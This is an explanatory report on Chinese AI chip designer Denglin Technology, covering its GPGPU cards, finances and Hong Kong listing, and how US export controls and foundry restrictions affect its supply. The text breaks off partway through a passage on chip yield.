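# Denglin Technology, US export controls and China's search for substitutes for Nvidia chips

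## What is Denglin Technology, and what do its chips do?

Denglin Technology (登临科技) is a Chinese company that designs artificial intelligence processors and sells them, mostly as plug-in cards, to businesses and institutions in China. Its headquarters are in Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 10 November 2026. The company is small. It ranked third by revenue in 2025 in AI chips for organisations that run their own servers, with about 1% of sales in that segment. It attracts interest largely because US export controls have, since October 2022, restricted what Nvidia, the American market leader, may sell to China, and have led Chinese buyers to look for domestic substitutes.

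Denglin's products are general-purpose graphics processing units (GPGPUs). A graphics processor has many small calculating units that work side by side, because drawing an image means doing the same calculation for every point on the screen. Running an AI model also means repeating the same calculation many times, and a GPGPU is a programmable chip of this type adapted for general calculation instead of drawing. Some buyers want such chips for training, the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers (its parameters). Others want them for inference, which means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or find a scratch in a photograph of a car door. Denglin advertises its newer cards for both but sells them mainly for inference.

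### From Vivante to the Hong Kong exchange

The founders came from Vivante, a company that licensed designs for small embedded graphics processors to other chipmakers. *登临科技过聆讯，专注于GPU领域，估值约72亿元* (金融界, 2026), a finance site's summary of the listing documents, names four of them. Wang Chenhui, the chairman and chief executive, had been a senior engineer at Vivante, Wang Ping had been an architecture manager and Li Jianwen had been a vice-president for product development. The fourth, Wang Zhenyu, has since died. They started Denglin in November 2017 with registered capital of just RMB 250,000 (a US dollar buys about RMB 6.7). *In Nvidia's Shadow, a Chinese Chipmaker Takes a Different Route* (Lucia, 2026) reports that the team then spent six months visiting customers and suppliers before settling on a design.

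It is less clear where Denglin started. Lucia says the company began in Shanghai and moved its headquarters to Suzhou in 2024. 杨 (2026), in *GPGPU企业登临科技登陆港交所*, also says it moved from Shanghai in 2024, and adds that Suzhou investors had put money in well before then. 金融界 says it was founded in Suzhou. The Shanghai account has more support, but a firm can register in one city and work in another, so one account may refer to where Denglin registered and the other to where it worked.

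The largest outside shareholder is Northern Light Venture Capital, which incubated the company and holds 10.14%. Oriza Holdings, an investment group owned by the city of Suzhou, has invested about RMB 650 million for nearly 10%. 杨 also lists as investors the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund, the state electronics group CETC, Qualcomm China (an arm of the American phone-chip company), and a fund tied to Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker and early Denglin customer. The founders and their holding vehicles still control 36.22% of the shares.

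Denglin is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, produces the silicon, and other contractors package and test it. Foundries offer their technology in generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors and usually more calculation per watt. Denglin claims its chips are more efficient than conventional designs *at the same node*. That claim doesn't establish how they compare with the chips of a rival that has access to a newer node.

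The listing took most of 2026. 每日经济新闻's *登临科技，港股IPO，获证监会备案* (2026) dates the confidential application to 27 February, the exchange's hearing to 25 October and the Chinese securities regulator's clearance to 6 November. Denglin listed under Chapter 18C, the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies, on the track for firms with revenue below HK$250 million. It sold 6.125 million shares, a tenth of the company, at HK$231 each. 登临科技's *最终发售价及配发结果* (2026), the company's announcement of the result, puts the proceeds at HK$1,414.9 million before costs and HK$1,312.4 million after.

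Demand was lukewarm, and Denglin priced its shares at the bottom of a range that ran up to HK$288. Five cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before an offering opens, took 45.7% of the shares. The stock closed its first day at HK$213, down 7.8%, according to *Denglin raises capital for AI expansion* (Peddie, 2026).

### The design, and how far it is compatible with CUDA

Denglin calls its architecture GPU+, or Minsky. According to RFID世界网's *国产GPGPU第三股登临上市* (2026), each chip combines general-purpose GPU cores, specialised AI units and a fast on-chip memory. The company wants its chips to fall between ASICs and GPUs. An ASIC's circuits are fixed for one kind of calculation, so it uses less power than a GPU but, unlike a GPU, cannot adapt when models change. In Denglin's design, the specialised units are meant to handle the heavy, repetitive AI arithmetic, and the programmable cores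 everything else. The on-chip memory keeps data that the calculation will need again, so the chip uses the slower external memory less often.

In an undated slide deck for customers, Denglin claims that its KS38 card has two to three times the performance and three to four times the energy efficiency of an "international mainstream flagship". The deck does not name the flagship, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The test models are ResNet-50, which classifies images, YOLOv5s, which locates objects in them, and BERT, which analyses text. All three are tiny by current standards. Small models suit a chip with a lot of on-chip memory, because much of the model may fit in that memory, so the results are a poor guide to how the card handles a large language model.

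Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a customer who leaves Nvidia risks having to rewrite it. To address this, Denglin offers a software stack called Hamming, which RFID世界网 describes as fully compatible with CUDA and with OpenCL, an open alternative. According to the slides, a programmer using the small KS20 card installs Denglin's driver and development kit, adds the header files from CUDA 11, and compiles the CUDA source code with Denglin's own compiler, dlcc. The slides therefore show compatibility with source code, and a program already compiled for an Nvidia chip would need compiling again. CUDA 11 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has released two major versions since. The claim of full compatibility looks overstated for code that depends on the newer features, unless Denglin has added support for them since it made the slides.

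Many customers will never use CUDA directly, because they work with frameworks such as PyTorch, or with vLLM, a program for serving language models. The slides list both as supported. They also list Chinese operating systems (Kylin, openEuler) and the Chinese LoongArch processor family, which helps Denglin sell to buyers who must purchase domestic equipment. Lucia reports that in October 2026 the KS cards completed compatibility testing and optimisation for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent Chinese language model. This shows that the model runs on the cards, but not how fast. Denglin evidently regards the software as unfinished, since it has allocated about 20% of the listing proceeds to software tools, according to 东方财富网's *新股招股丨「通用图形处理器提供商」登临科技启动招股* (2026), a digest of the prospectus.

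### Three generations of cards

Denglin received its first chip samples in early 2021, and *Denglin Technology*, an undated profile by Peddie, dates the release of the first Goldwasser products to that autumn. Goldwasser II came next, using an architecture from 2022. The KS series uses a third version from 2024 and went on sale in 2025. The table gives the highest figure in each family. TOPS are trillions of operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), TFLOPS are trillions of operations per second on 16-bit fractional numbers (FP16), and bandwidth is how much data the chip can read from its external memory each second.

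| Family | Peak INT8 | Peak FP16 | Memory | Peak bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser I | 256 TOPS | 64 TFLOPS | 8–64 GB | 239 GB/s | 55 W |
| Goldwasser II | 512 TOPS | 256 TFLOPS | 32–128 GB | 192 GB/s | 95 W |
| KS | 560 TOPS | 280 TFLOPS | 8–128 GB | 819.2 GB/s | 130 W |

All the figures here come from Denglin and are theoretical peaks rather than measured speeds. They also vary widely within a family. The KS20, which typically draws 25 W, is rated at 70 TOPS and 102.4 GB/s of bandwidth, each exactly an eighth of the highest figure in the KS family.

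The cards' low power use is a selling point. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Denglin advances Hong Kong IPO plans* that many of Denglin's customers work in existing buildings with limited electricity and ordinary server cooling, where a card that draws 130 W or less may go into a machine they already own.

The main change from Goldwasser II to KS was in the memory. Memory bandwidth more than quadrupled, while peak INT8 arithmetic rose by 9%. Goldwasser II had lower bandwidth than its predecessor, but this mattered less when the typical job was analysing camera footage with a small model than it does for running language models.

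### What low-power memory costs

Most high-end AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and supply it with data very quickly. HBM is expensive, and US export controls cover it. Denglin chose LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. LPDDR is slower than HBM, but it is cheaper, uses less energy and is easier to obtain.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. Take a model with 14 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. That makes 14 GB to read per token. At the KS family's peak of 819.2 GB/s,

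$$\frac{819.2\ \text{GB/s}}{14\ \text{GB per token}} \approx 58\ \text{tokens per second}$$

is the ceiling for a single stream of text, however fast the arithmetic. Real speeds will be lower, since no memory sustains its peak. Still, 58 tokens a second is faster than anyone reads, and for a company chatbot it is perfectly usable. On Goldwasser II the same sum gives about 14, and on the little KS20 about 7.

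The H20 is a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market to meet US limits. Its 96 GB version is usually listed with about 4,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and 296 TOPS at INT8. With that bandwidth, it could produce up to 286 tokens a second from the same model, nearly five times the KS figure. The KS has a higher arithmetic peak, at 560 TOPS, almost twice the H20's.

That arithmetic advantage makes almost no difference for a single conversation. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 28 billion operations, so at 58 tokens a second the KS would use about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic. It can use more when a server handles many conversations together, because the chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them. By the same rough estimate, the KS would overtake the H20 in total output only at around 180 simultaneous conversations. The real number is higher,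 if the KS can overtake the H20 at all, because the chip must also read each conversation's stored context for every token. A private server in a mid-sized company may never have that many users at once. The KS compares better with the H20 in jobs that need a lot of arithmetic from the start, such as taking in a long document before answering, or image analysis.

Denglin tries to ease the bottleneck with more on-chip memory and with software that reuses data instead of refetching it. Both help with intermediate results and small models, but they cannot do much for the example above, because the model takes up 14 GB and the on-chip memory of an ordinary processor holds only megabytes.

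Changes to the models may help more. According to the slides, one KS20 can run a 30-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the model used 3 billion per token, the KS20's ceiling would be about 34 tokens a second, compared with 7 for the 14-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters. LPDDR suits such mixture models because they need a lot of memory but read relatively little of it at a time. Denglin seems to accept that the biggest installations need HBM, which is faster, and plans to use it in the second version of its next chip, Minsky IV, in late 2027.

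### Sales, losses and a few large customers

金融界 and RFID世界网 reproduce the main accounts from the listing documents. The adjusted result excludes share-based pay and other non-cash items.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (RMB million) | 27.9 | 82.6 | 171.3 | 200.4 |
| GPGPUs sold | 4,199 | 5,295 | 12,144 | 10,344 |
| Gross margin | 34.4% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 50.9% |
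| Research spending (RMB million) | 258 | 248 | 238 | 65 |
| Net result (RMB million) | −332 | −297 | −281 | −16 |
| Adjusted result (RMB million) | −278 | −224 | −204 | +21 |
| Revenue from top five customers | 98.4% | 85.1% | 83.0% | 90.4% |

Denglin's sales in the first four months of 2026 exceeded those for all of 2025. 北京商报's *登临科技通过聆讯 赴港上市提速* (2026) reports growth of 3,355% for the four months, but the base was only RMB 5.8 million. Peddie gives a later, unaudited figure of more than RMB 500 million for the first nine months of 2026, up about 592%. Sales are still rising, but much more slowly than these percentages suggest, from a monthly average of about RMB 50 million in January to April to about RMB 60 million in May to September.

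Nearly all of the jump comes from the KS line. Denglin sold 6,400 KS cards for RMB 75 million in 2025, and 10,246 for RMB 166 million in the first four months of 2026, when they made up 99% of the cards it sold. 杨 reports that the Goldwasser line will go out of production by the end of 2026.

Revenue divided by units gives an average KS price of about RMB 11,700 in 2025 and RMB 16,200 in early 2026. 金融界 lists these prices as RMB 117,000 and RMB 162,000, which is ten times too high. Blackwood puts the average for all Denglin cards in early 2026 at RMB 16,120 (about $2,430).

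Denglin's customers changed along with its product. In 2023, about 80% of card revenue came from "smart city" projects, in which local systems analyse traffic or security video. These were often custom jobs with slow delivery and thin margins. By early 2026 their share had fallen to 12.2%, while private clouds, meaning servers that a company runs for its own use, made up 83.0%.

Denglin's first adjusted profit, RMB 20.6 million, probably depended on licensing its designs. Besides cards, the company sells chip-design services and licences, which together brought in RMB 55.4 million in 2025, 32.3% of revenue. Licences alone earned RMB 32.8 million in the first four months of 2026. If their gross margin stayed at its 2025 level of 95%, they contributed about RMB 31 million of gross profit in that period, and without them Denglin would have made an adjusted loss of about RMB 10 million. On the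 same assumption, the margin on cards was a little over 40%, well below the company's overall 50.9%, and 杨 notes that the margin on KS cards has been falling. The prospectus describes the service and licensing income as transitional.

Denglin also depends on a handful of buyers. In early 2026, its top five customers accounted for RMB 181 million of its RMB 200 million in revenue. The largest accounted for 38% of revenue, and two new customers together accounted for 63.7%. Denglin could lose orders of this size as quickly as it won them. Revenue was somewhat less concentrated in the nine-month figures, with the top five customers accounting for 68.8% and the top three for 50.7%.

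Peddie also gives a cumulative total of more than 27,990 GPGPUs shipped by the end of September. The yearly sales in the table already add up to 31,982 by April, so Peddie's figure cannot be the total since the company began. It may cover only the KS series, or only 2026.

At the end of April, Denglin had RMB 449 million in cash and RMB 609 million in liabilities due within a year, so it needed the listing. The net proceeds are roughly RMB 1.1 billion, enough to cover more than four years of research spending at the 2025 rate.

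## How do US export controls reach a chip designer that owns no factory?

US export controls can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The foreign direct product rule, as this is known, covers nearly every advanced chip, because chip designers use software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and foundries in Taiwan and South Korea use American machines. A foundry that ships a restricted chip without a licence breaks US law, and few foundries would risk their access to those machines for a customer as small as Denglin.

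A fabless Chinese company sends its design files to a foundry abroad, which sends back the finished chips. The October 2022 rule that began the present controls covered both transfers (BIS, 2022). The foundry needs a licence to ship a restricted chip to China, and the Chinese designer needs one to send the production data for such a chip out of China if it created that data with certain US-controlled software. BIS advised foreign recipients of such files to check that the sender had a licence, since they may not legally act on files sent without one.

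### The performance thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange at least 600 GB/s of data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then reduced the A100's connection speed to 400 GB/s, kept its processing performance the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. The same rule restricted sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese factories producing logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, which limited the manufacturing Denglin could buy in China.

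A year later, BIS (2023) dropped connection speed from the chip test and based the new test on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries generally use at 16/14 nanometres and below. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise get round a TPP limit by connecting many small, efficient chips.

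| TPP of the chip | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lower |

Both categories need a licence for China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For the lower category, the 2023 rule created an exception that let a company ship after notifying BIS, provided BIS did not object. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt, which includes most gaming cards.

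### Where Denglin's KS cards fall

The top KS card's peak figures for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers give the same TPP:

$$560 \times 8 = 280 \times 16 = 4{,}480$$

That is 93% of the 4,800 line, and under the 2022 rule it would have been enough to keep the card unrestricted. Under the 2023 rule the answer depends on area. If a single chip does all the work, its density reaches 5.92 at

$$\frac{4{,}480}{5.92} \approx 757\ \text{mm}^2$$

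and any chip of that size or smaller is in the upper category. A larger chip does not escape either. It drops into the lower category and stays there until its area passes 2,800 mm², while standard chipmaking equipment cannot print a single piece of silicon much larger than 858 mm². So a single-chip KS with three-dimensional transistors would be restricted at any size a foundry could make, unless the data-centre exemption applied.

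The number of chips on a card also matters, because BIS scores each packaged chip rather than the whole card. Denglin does not appear to have published the chip's area or the number of chips on its top card, so the table covers several possibilities. Its figures are calculated from advertised peak performance and are not an official classification.

| Chips sharing the work | TPP per chip | Upper category if each chip is | Lower category if each chip is |
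|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | up to 757 mm² | 757 to 2,800 mm² |
| 2 | 2,240 | up to 378 mm² | 378 to 700 mm² |
| 3 or more | under 1,500 | never | never |

The small KS20, at 70 × 8 = 560, is far below every threshold. Its figures are exactly one eighth of the family's top figures, which hints at a multi-chip design. But eight KS20 cards would draw about 200 W, and no KS card draws more than 130 W, so the top card is probably not just eight KS20s on one board. Denglin could also have made the KS20 by switching off most of a larger chip.

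The data-centre exemption looks like a weak defence for Denglin's bigger cards. The company now earns most of its card revenue from private clouds, and a supplier that advertises server cards for language models would have trouble arguing that it does not market them for data centres. A company could still argue that a few cards in an office server cupboard are not a data centre.

Nvidia's H20 shows how a designer can work to these limits on purpose. Its 296 trillion operations give a TPP of 2,368, just short of 2,400, and on a chip of about 814 mm² the density is 2.9, just short of 3.2. The KS has nearly twice the arithmetic, so as a single chip it would fall on the restricted side of lines that Nvidia cut the H20 to avoid. (The US government later required a licence for the H20 anyway.)

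### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

BIS next restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of AI chips. The law firm Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules in the last weeks of the Biden administration, beginning in December 2024. The December rule controlled HBM with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the memory package, a threshold that all HBM then in production exceeded.

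The rule had little effect on the KS, which uses LPDDR, but it directly affects Denglin's plan to put HBM in the second version of Minsky IV. Denglin cannot simply buy HBM from South Korea and have a Chinese contractor attach it to a processor, because the memory itself now needs a licence to enter China.

### The foundry presumption, January 2025

Thresholds work only if someone measures the chip honestly, and the foundry often knows less about a design than its customer does. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, which the United States had barred from receiving it. TSMC had made matching chips for another Chinese customer, Sophgo.

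BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reversed the burden of proof. Under the rule's foundry presumption, BIS now presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below belongs in the upper category and that its maker intends it for data centres. The presumption about data centres removes the exemption for chips intended for other uses, and with it the exception that only requires makers to notify BIS.

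Until November 2026 there were three ways to overcome the presumption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets them out:

- BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer.
- The foundry verified the finished chip itself.
- One of 24 packaging companies approved by BIS packaged the chip and verified that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The foundry's own check used the same transistor limit. For chips without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

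The limit restricted older technology less than it may seem. The transistor count is estimated by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million, so a chip made with it could measure up to about 330 mm². At 16 nanometres, the process fits about 29 million, so the limit allows over 1,000 mm², which is larger than any single piece of silicon a foundry can print. A Chinese designer using 16 nanometres and one piece of silicon per package could therefore always pass.

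Passing removed the presumption, but the ordinary thresholds still applied. A KS with a single 330 mm² chip would have a performance density of 13.6, more than twice the upper limit. If TSMC or another foreign foundry made the top KS card at 7 nanometres without a licence, then either the card divides the work among several chips or someone judged that the data-centre exemption applied, and the published figures are not enough to determine which.

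### What changed in November 2026

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. Most of the text concerns data centres, but a shorter part reduces what BIS calls the "pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips.

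According to 이, neither the foundry's own check nor the packaging company's check now works for a designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia. BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the group, which 이 explains as a response to Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia and split designs to stay under the transistor limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also finds that the available routes now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

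Denglin has its headquarters in Suzhou, so it fails both checks. It could in principle still become an approved designer, but this is unrealistic. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese companies, but no firm from mainland China. BIS created the provisional "authorised" status for designers from Taiwan and countries friendly to the United States. In a rule issued in April, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026, which gave those designers more time but did not help Denglin.

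Otherwise, the foundry needs an export licence or another exception that fits. It would have to apply for the licence, and the policy for Chinese companies has been to presume denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed that policy in January, but only for certain chips exported from the United States, which now get case-by-case review. A Denglin chip shipped from Taiwan does not qualify, even if it is much weaker than an American chip that does.

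The new rule presumes that any chip made abroad at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip, which makes the performance thresholds mostly irrelevant to such chips. Even a KS20, with a TPP of 560, counts as restricted if it is made on such a process, and neither Denglin nor the foundry can rebut the presumption by measuring the chip's performance. The thresholds still matter for chips made on older processes, which the presumption does not cover.

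A foreign subsidiary would not help Denglin avoid the licence requirement for advanced chips. Since November 2023, the requirement has applied to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent wherever they operate, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance in May. The Hong Kong listing does not help either, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

The transition period is short. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way, which might save a shipment but not an order still in production. Comments close on 19 January 2027. When companies complained in 2023 about the speed of the first rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

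The rule's main part may help Denglin find customers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies that can no longer rent as much Nvidia capacity abroad may buy more domestic chips. But companies that rent on that scale mostly train large models, while Denglin sells mainly to companies that run finished ones.

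### The Entity List

These limits all depend on the chip or the kind of company that designed it, but the Entity List, kept by BIS, names specific organisations. They may receive US-controlled goods and technology only under licence, and for many of them this includes even ordinary items. For some, BIS extends the requirement to a wide range of foreign-made goods. The October 2022 rule did this to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, several of them connected with supercomputers. A chip designer subject to the extended requirement could lose access to an old 28-nanometre process that an unlisted competitor can still use.

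Denglin does not appear to be on the Entity List. BIS added other Chinese AI chip designers in October 2023 and January 2025, but not Denglin. It can add a company without warning, so a check of the list is reliable only for the day it is made.

Some of Denglin's shareholders have connections to listed organisations. Hikvision, which is tied to one of the investing funds, has been on the list since 2019, and so have several research institutes of CETC, another investor. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026. The extension would not cover Denglin even if it were in force, because the largest outside shareholder has 10.14%, so CETC and the fund tied to Hikvision together cannot own much more than a fifth.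 Their stakes could still lead a cautious foundry to ask questions, and The Straits Times reports that TSMC now looks at its customers' major shareholders.

### The case for the controls, and China's objection

BIS justified the first rule on the grounds that China's armed forces and police could use computing power for nuclear weapons design, military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens. The 2026 rule adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to these concerns, and focuses more on the large models that make such activities easier. In its press release, BIS (2026) presents the change as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments.

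The surveillance argument for export controls applies less to Denglin now than it once did, because "smart city" video projects no longer bring in most of its card revenue. The argument about training powerful models fits poorly, since a card with slow memory is poorly suited to training them. BIS would presumably answer that a foundry cannot tell a harmless inference chip from a disguised training chip, and the Huawei case gives that answer some force. But it justifies a strict check better than it justifies refusing to accept any check from a Chinese designer.

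American critics have worried more about the effect on industry. In one of the 43 responses that BIS received to the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. Another commenter predicted that companies unable to follow the rules would "over-comply" and refuse legal business. BIS rejected the complaint that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it did simplify the chip test.

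China has warned of retaliation over the November rule, according to The Straits Times. Its commerce ministry has argued since 2022 that Washington stretches national security to hold back Chinese companies, and that it disrupts supply chains by applying American law to trade between other countries. The point about jurisdiction is hard to dismiss in Denglin's case, because a Taiwanese factory may need Washington's permission to deliver chips to the Chinese company that designed them. China's threat is also credible, since in December 2024, a day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

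## Who can manufacture Denglin's chips now?

The November 2026 rule threatens designers that buy advanced chips from foundries in Taiwan or South Korea, but matters much less to those that already use a Chinese foundry. It is unclear which group Denglin belongs to. 金融界's summary of the listing documents names no supplier or process node. The speed and power use of the KS cards don't show where the chips are made, since both depend on the design as well as the node.

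The few clues about who makes Denglin's chips are weak. Lucia writes that the move to Suzhou brought Denglin closer to the semiconductor supply chain, but a company in Suzhou can still have its chips made abroad. Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company, bought shares in the offering, according to 中国经济网's *登临科技募14亿港元首日破发 通富微电光大理财浮亏7.8%* (2026). That does not show that Tongfu packages Denglin's chips.

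Denglin has acknowledged that manufacturing is a problem for its industry. In October, 北京商报 reported the company as saying that growth in chips for public clouds was slowing because Nvidia and AMD could not sell their best products in China, and Chinese designers could not get enough advanced manufacturing capacity to fill the gap. Denglin said that products for companies' own servers were less constrained. That may well be true of capacity, because a small buyer needs few wafers, the silicon discs that contractors cut into chips. But Denglin said this before the November rule, which has no exemption for chips sold to private companies.

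Denglin would lose nearly all of its card sales if its foundry stopped making KS chips.

### How foreign foundries became harder to use

Biren, a Shanghai designer of larger AI processors, ran into the controls first. When the United States announced them in October 2022, TSMC was making Biren's BR100 processor on a 7-nanometre process. Biren advertised a connection speed of 640 GB/s for the chip, just above the new limit of 600 GB/s. The press reported that month that TSMC had suspended production for Biren. The company then lowered the advertised speed to 576 GB/s.

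After the 2023 rule, designers had to reduce computing power rather than connection speed. MetaX and Enflame, two other Shanghai companies, reportedly submitted less powerful designs to TSMC late that year to keep using its factories. In November 2024, after TSMC silicon was found in a Huawei processor, TSMC reportedly told Chinese customers that it would stop making their AI chips at 7 nanometres and below.

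郑 (2026), in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, reports that many makers of car and server chips adjusted their designs to stay below the 30-billion-transistor threshold in the foundry presumption of January 2025. This no longer helps them, because the restriction now depends on where a company is headquartered, which it cannot change by redesigning a chip.

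### What TSMC and Samsung have reportedly done

郑 cites unnamed market sources as saying that TSMC has suspended affected Chinese customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they have a US export licence, and that Samsung has told some Chinese customers it is pausing supplies of chips awaiting review. TSMC did not answer the newspaper's questions, but had said earlier that it follows the law and does not comment on rumours. The article includes no response from Samsung.

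The same sources say that a Chinese customer without a licence can, in principle, use only TSMC's older processes, such as 28 and 40 nanometres, and cannot get HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also reportedly checking orders placed through foreign subsidiaries and middlemen.

Some Chinese companies say their orders continue. ASR Microelectronics, which designs wireless chips, denied on 19 November that TSMC had stopped making its chips at 12 nanometres and below. SigmaStar, which designs chips for surveillance cameras, said four days later that production was normal. Both referred to classifications from BIS. A designer can ask BIS to rule formally on whether a chip is controlled, and according to 郑, a foundry can keep making a chip that BIS has ruled is not controlled. Their statements are therefore compatible with a suspension that covers only chips that BIS has not classified.

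A classification would probably help Denglin's small KS20 more than its top KS card, because a ruling on the top card might only confirm that it needs a licence. Timing is a problem even for harmless products. The product director of a Shenzhen chip company told 郑 that ordinary consumer and car chips would probably get approval, but nobody could predict how long it would take with so many companies applying at once.

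Samsung may be somewhat easier to deal with than TSMC. A supply-chain source told 郑 that TSMC's advanced lines were full of foreign orders and its checks were stricter, while some Chinese AI chip designers were still competing for a limited allocation at Samsung. TSMC does not need these customers much. Mainland China supplied 5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 8% a year earlier, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand for advanced processes far exceeded what it could supply.

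### Share prices after the rule

Shares in Chinese AI chip designers fell sharply on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, with Enflame down 20%, MetaX 14.7% and Moore Threads 8.3%. *美国BIS更新14nm及以上代工审批规定 A股AI芯片股19日下挫* (观点地产网, 2026) reports that a rumour had spread the evening before that Samsung was checking more closely who was behind its foundry orders, and that an unsourced message about affected companies circulated on the day. Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX said their operations were normal, but the selling continued. On 25 November Biren lost 24.7% and Iluvatar 18.5%, and both reached record lows, as did MetaX.

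These falls don't reliably show which company has a supply problem. MetaX had one of the largest falls, but 郑's supply-chain source thinks it faces relatively little risk of interruption because it has largely moved production of its C600 series to China.

Denglin's shares were already falling before BIS filed the rule on 16 November. They touched HK$197 on 12 November, according to 智通财经's *登临科技-P(09917)再跌近5%创上市新低* (2026), which pointed to the company's dependence on five customers. On 19 November they opened 9.8% higher at HK$212, then dropped as low as HK$169.1, almost 27% below the offer price. 智通财经 linked that day's trading to new business figures from Denglin and did not mention the rule, but the rule probably contributed, given what happened to the company's rivals within hours.

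Only roughly 30,000 shares out of 60.8 million had changed hands at the time of the report, though, for a turnover of HK$5.2 million. Denglin had warned in its allotment announcement that a few shareholders held most of the stock and that even small trades could move the price sharply. It is unclear whether Denglin has made any statement about the rule or its foundry orders.

The weak share price cost Denglin a little extra funding. The underwriters had an option to buy up to 612,500 more shares from the company at the offer price, for about HK$141 million, but 金融界's *登临科技-P全球发售稳定价格期结束，超额配股权未行使失效* (2026) reports that they let it lapse on 5 December. Blackwood lists manufacturing commitments among the intended uses of the listing money, so Denglin has slightly less to offer a foundry.

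### Whether Chinese foundries have room

The obvious alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry and the main Chinese source of chips at 16/14 nanometres and below. It was nearly full before the rule took effect, using 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that it had slowed engineering and research runs to ship urgent orders. 郑 quotes an industry source who says that foundries normally reserve about 5% of capacity for such runs. A designer moving to SMIC needs one to test its chip, so the shortage affects newcomers before it affects established customers.

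Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, reported 102.9% utilisation, and its chairman said it could not meet at least half of its orders. But Hua Hong mainly makes power-management chips, microcontrollers and flash memory, so spare capacity there would not necessarily help a designer of AI processors.

Those figures are company-wide, and most of the companies' output uses older processes. Capacity on the advanced lines seems to be even tighter. Lin Meibing, an analyst at the Chinese research firm ICTIME, told 郑 that customers had already taken almost all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that little new capacity would arrive before the second half. Zhao said the most popular machines needed to expand capacity take 16 to 24 months to arrive, and the scarcest take longer. Zhao expects wafers to remain very scarce throughout 2027.

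Allocated wafers also do not turn into a fixed number of chips. Dust and other flaws ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. A simple model gives the share of working chips, $Y$, as

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

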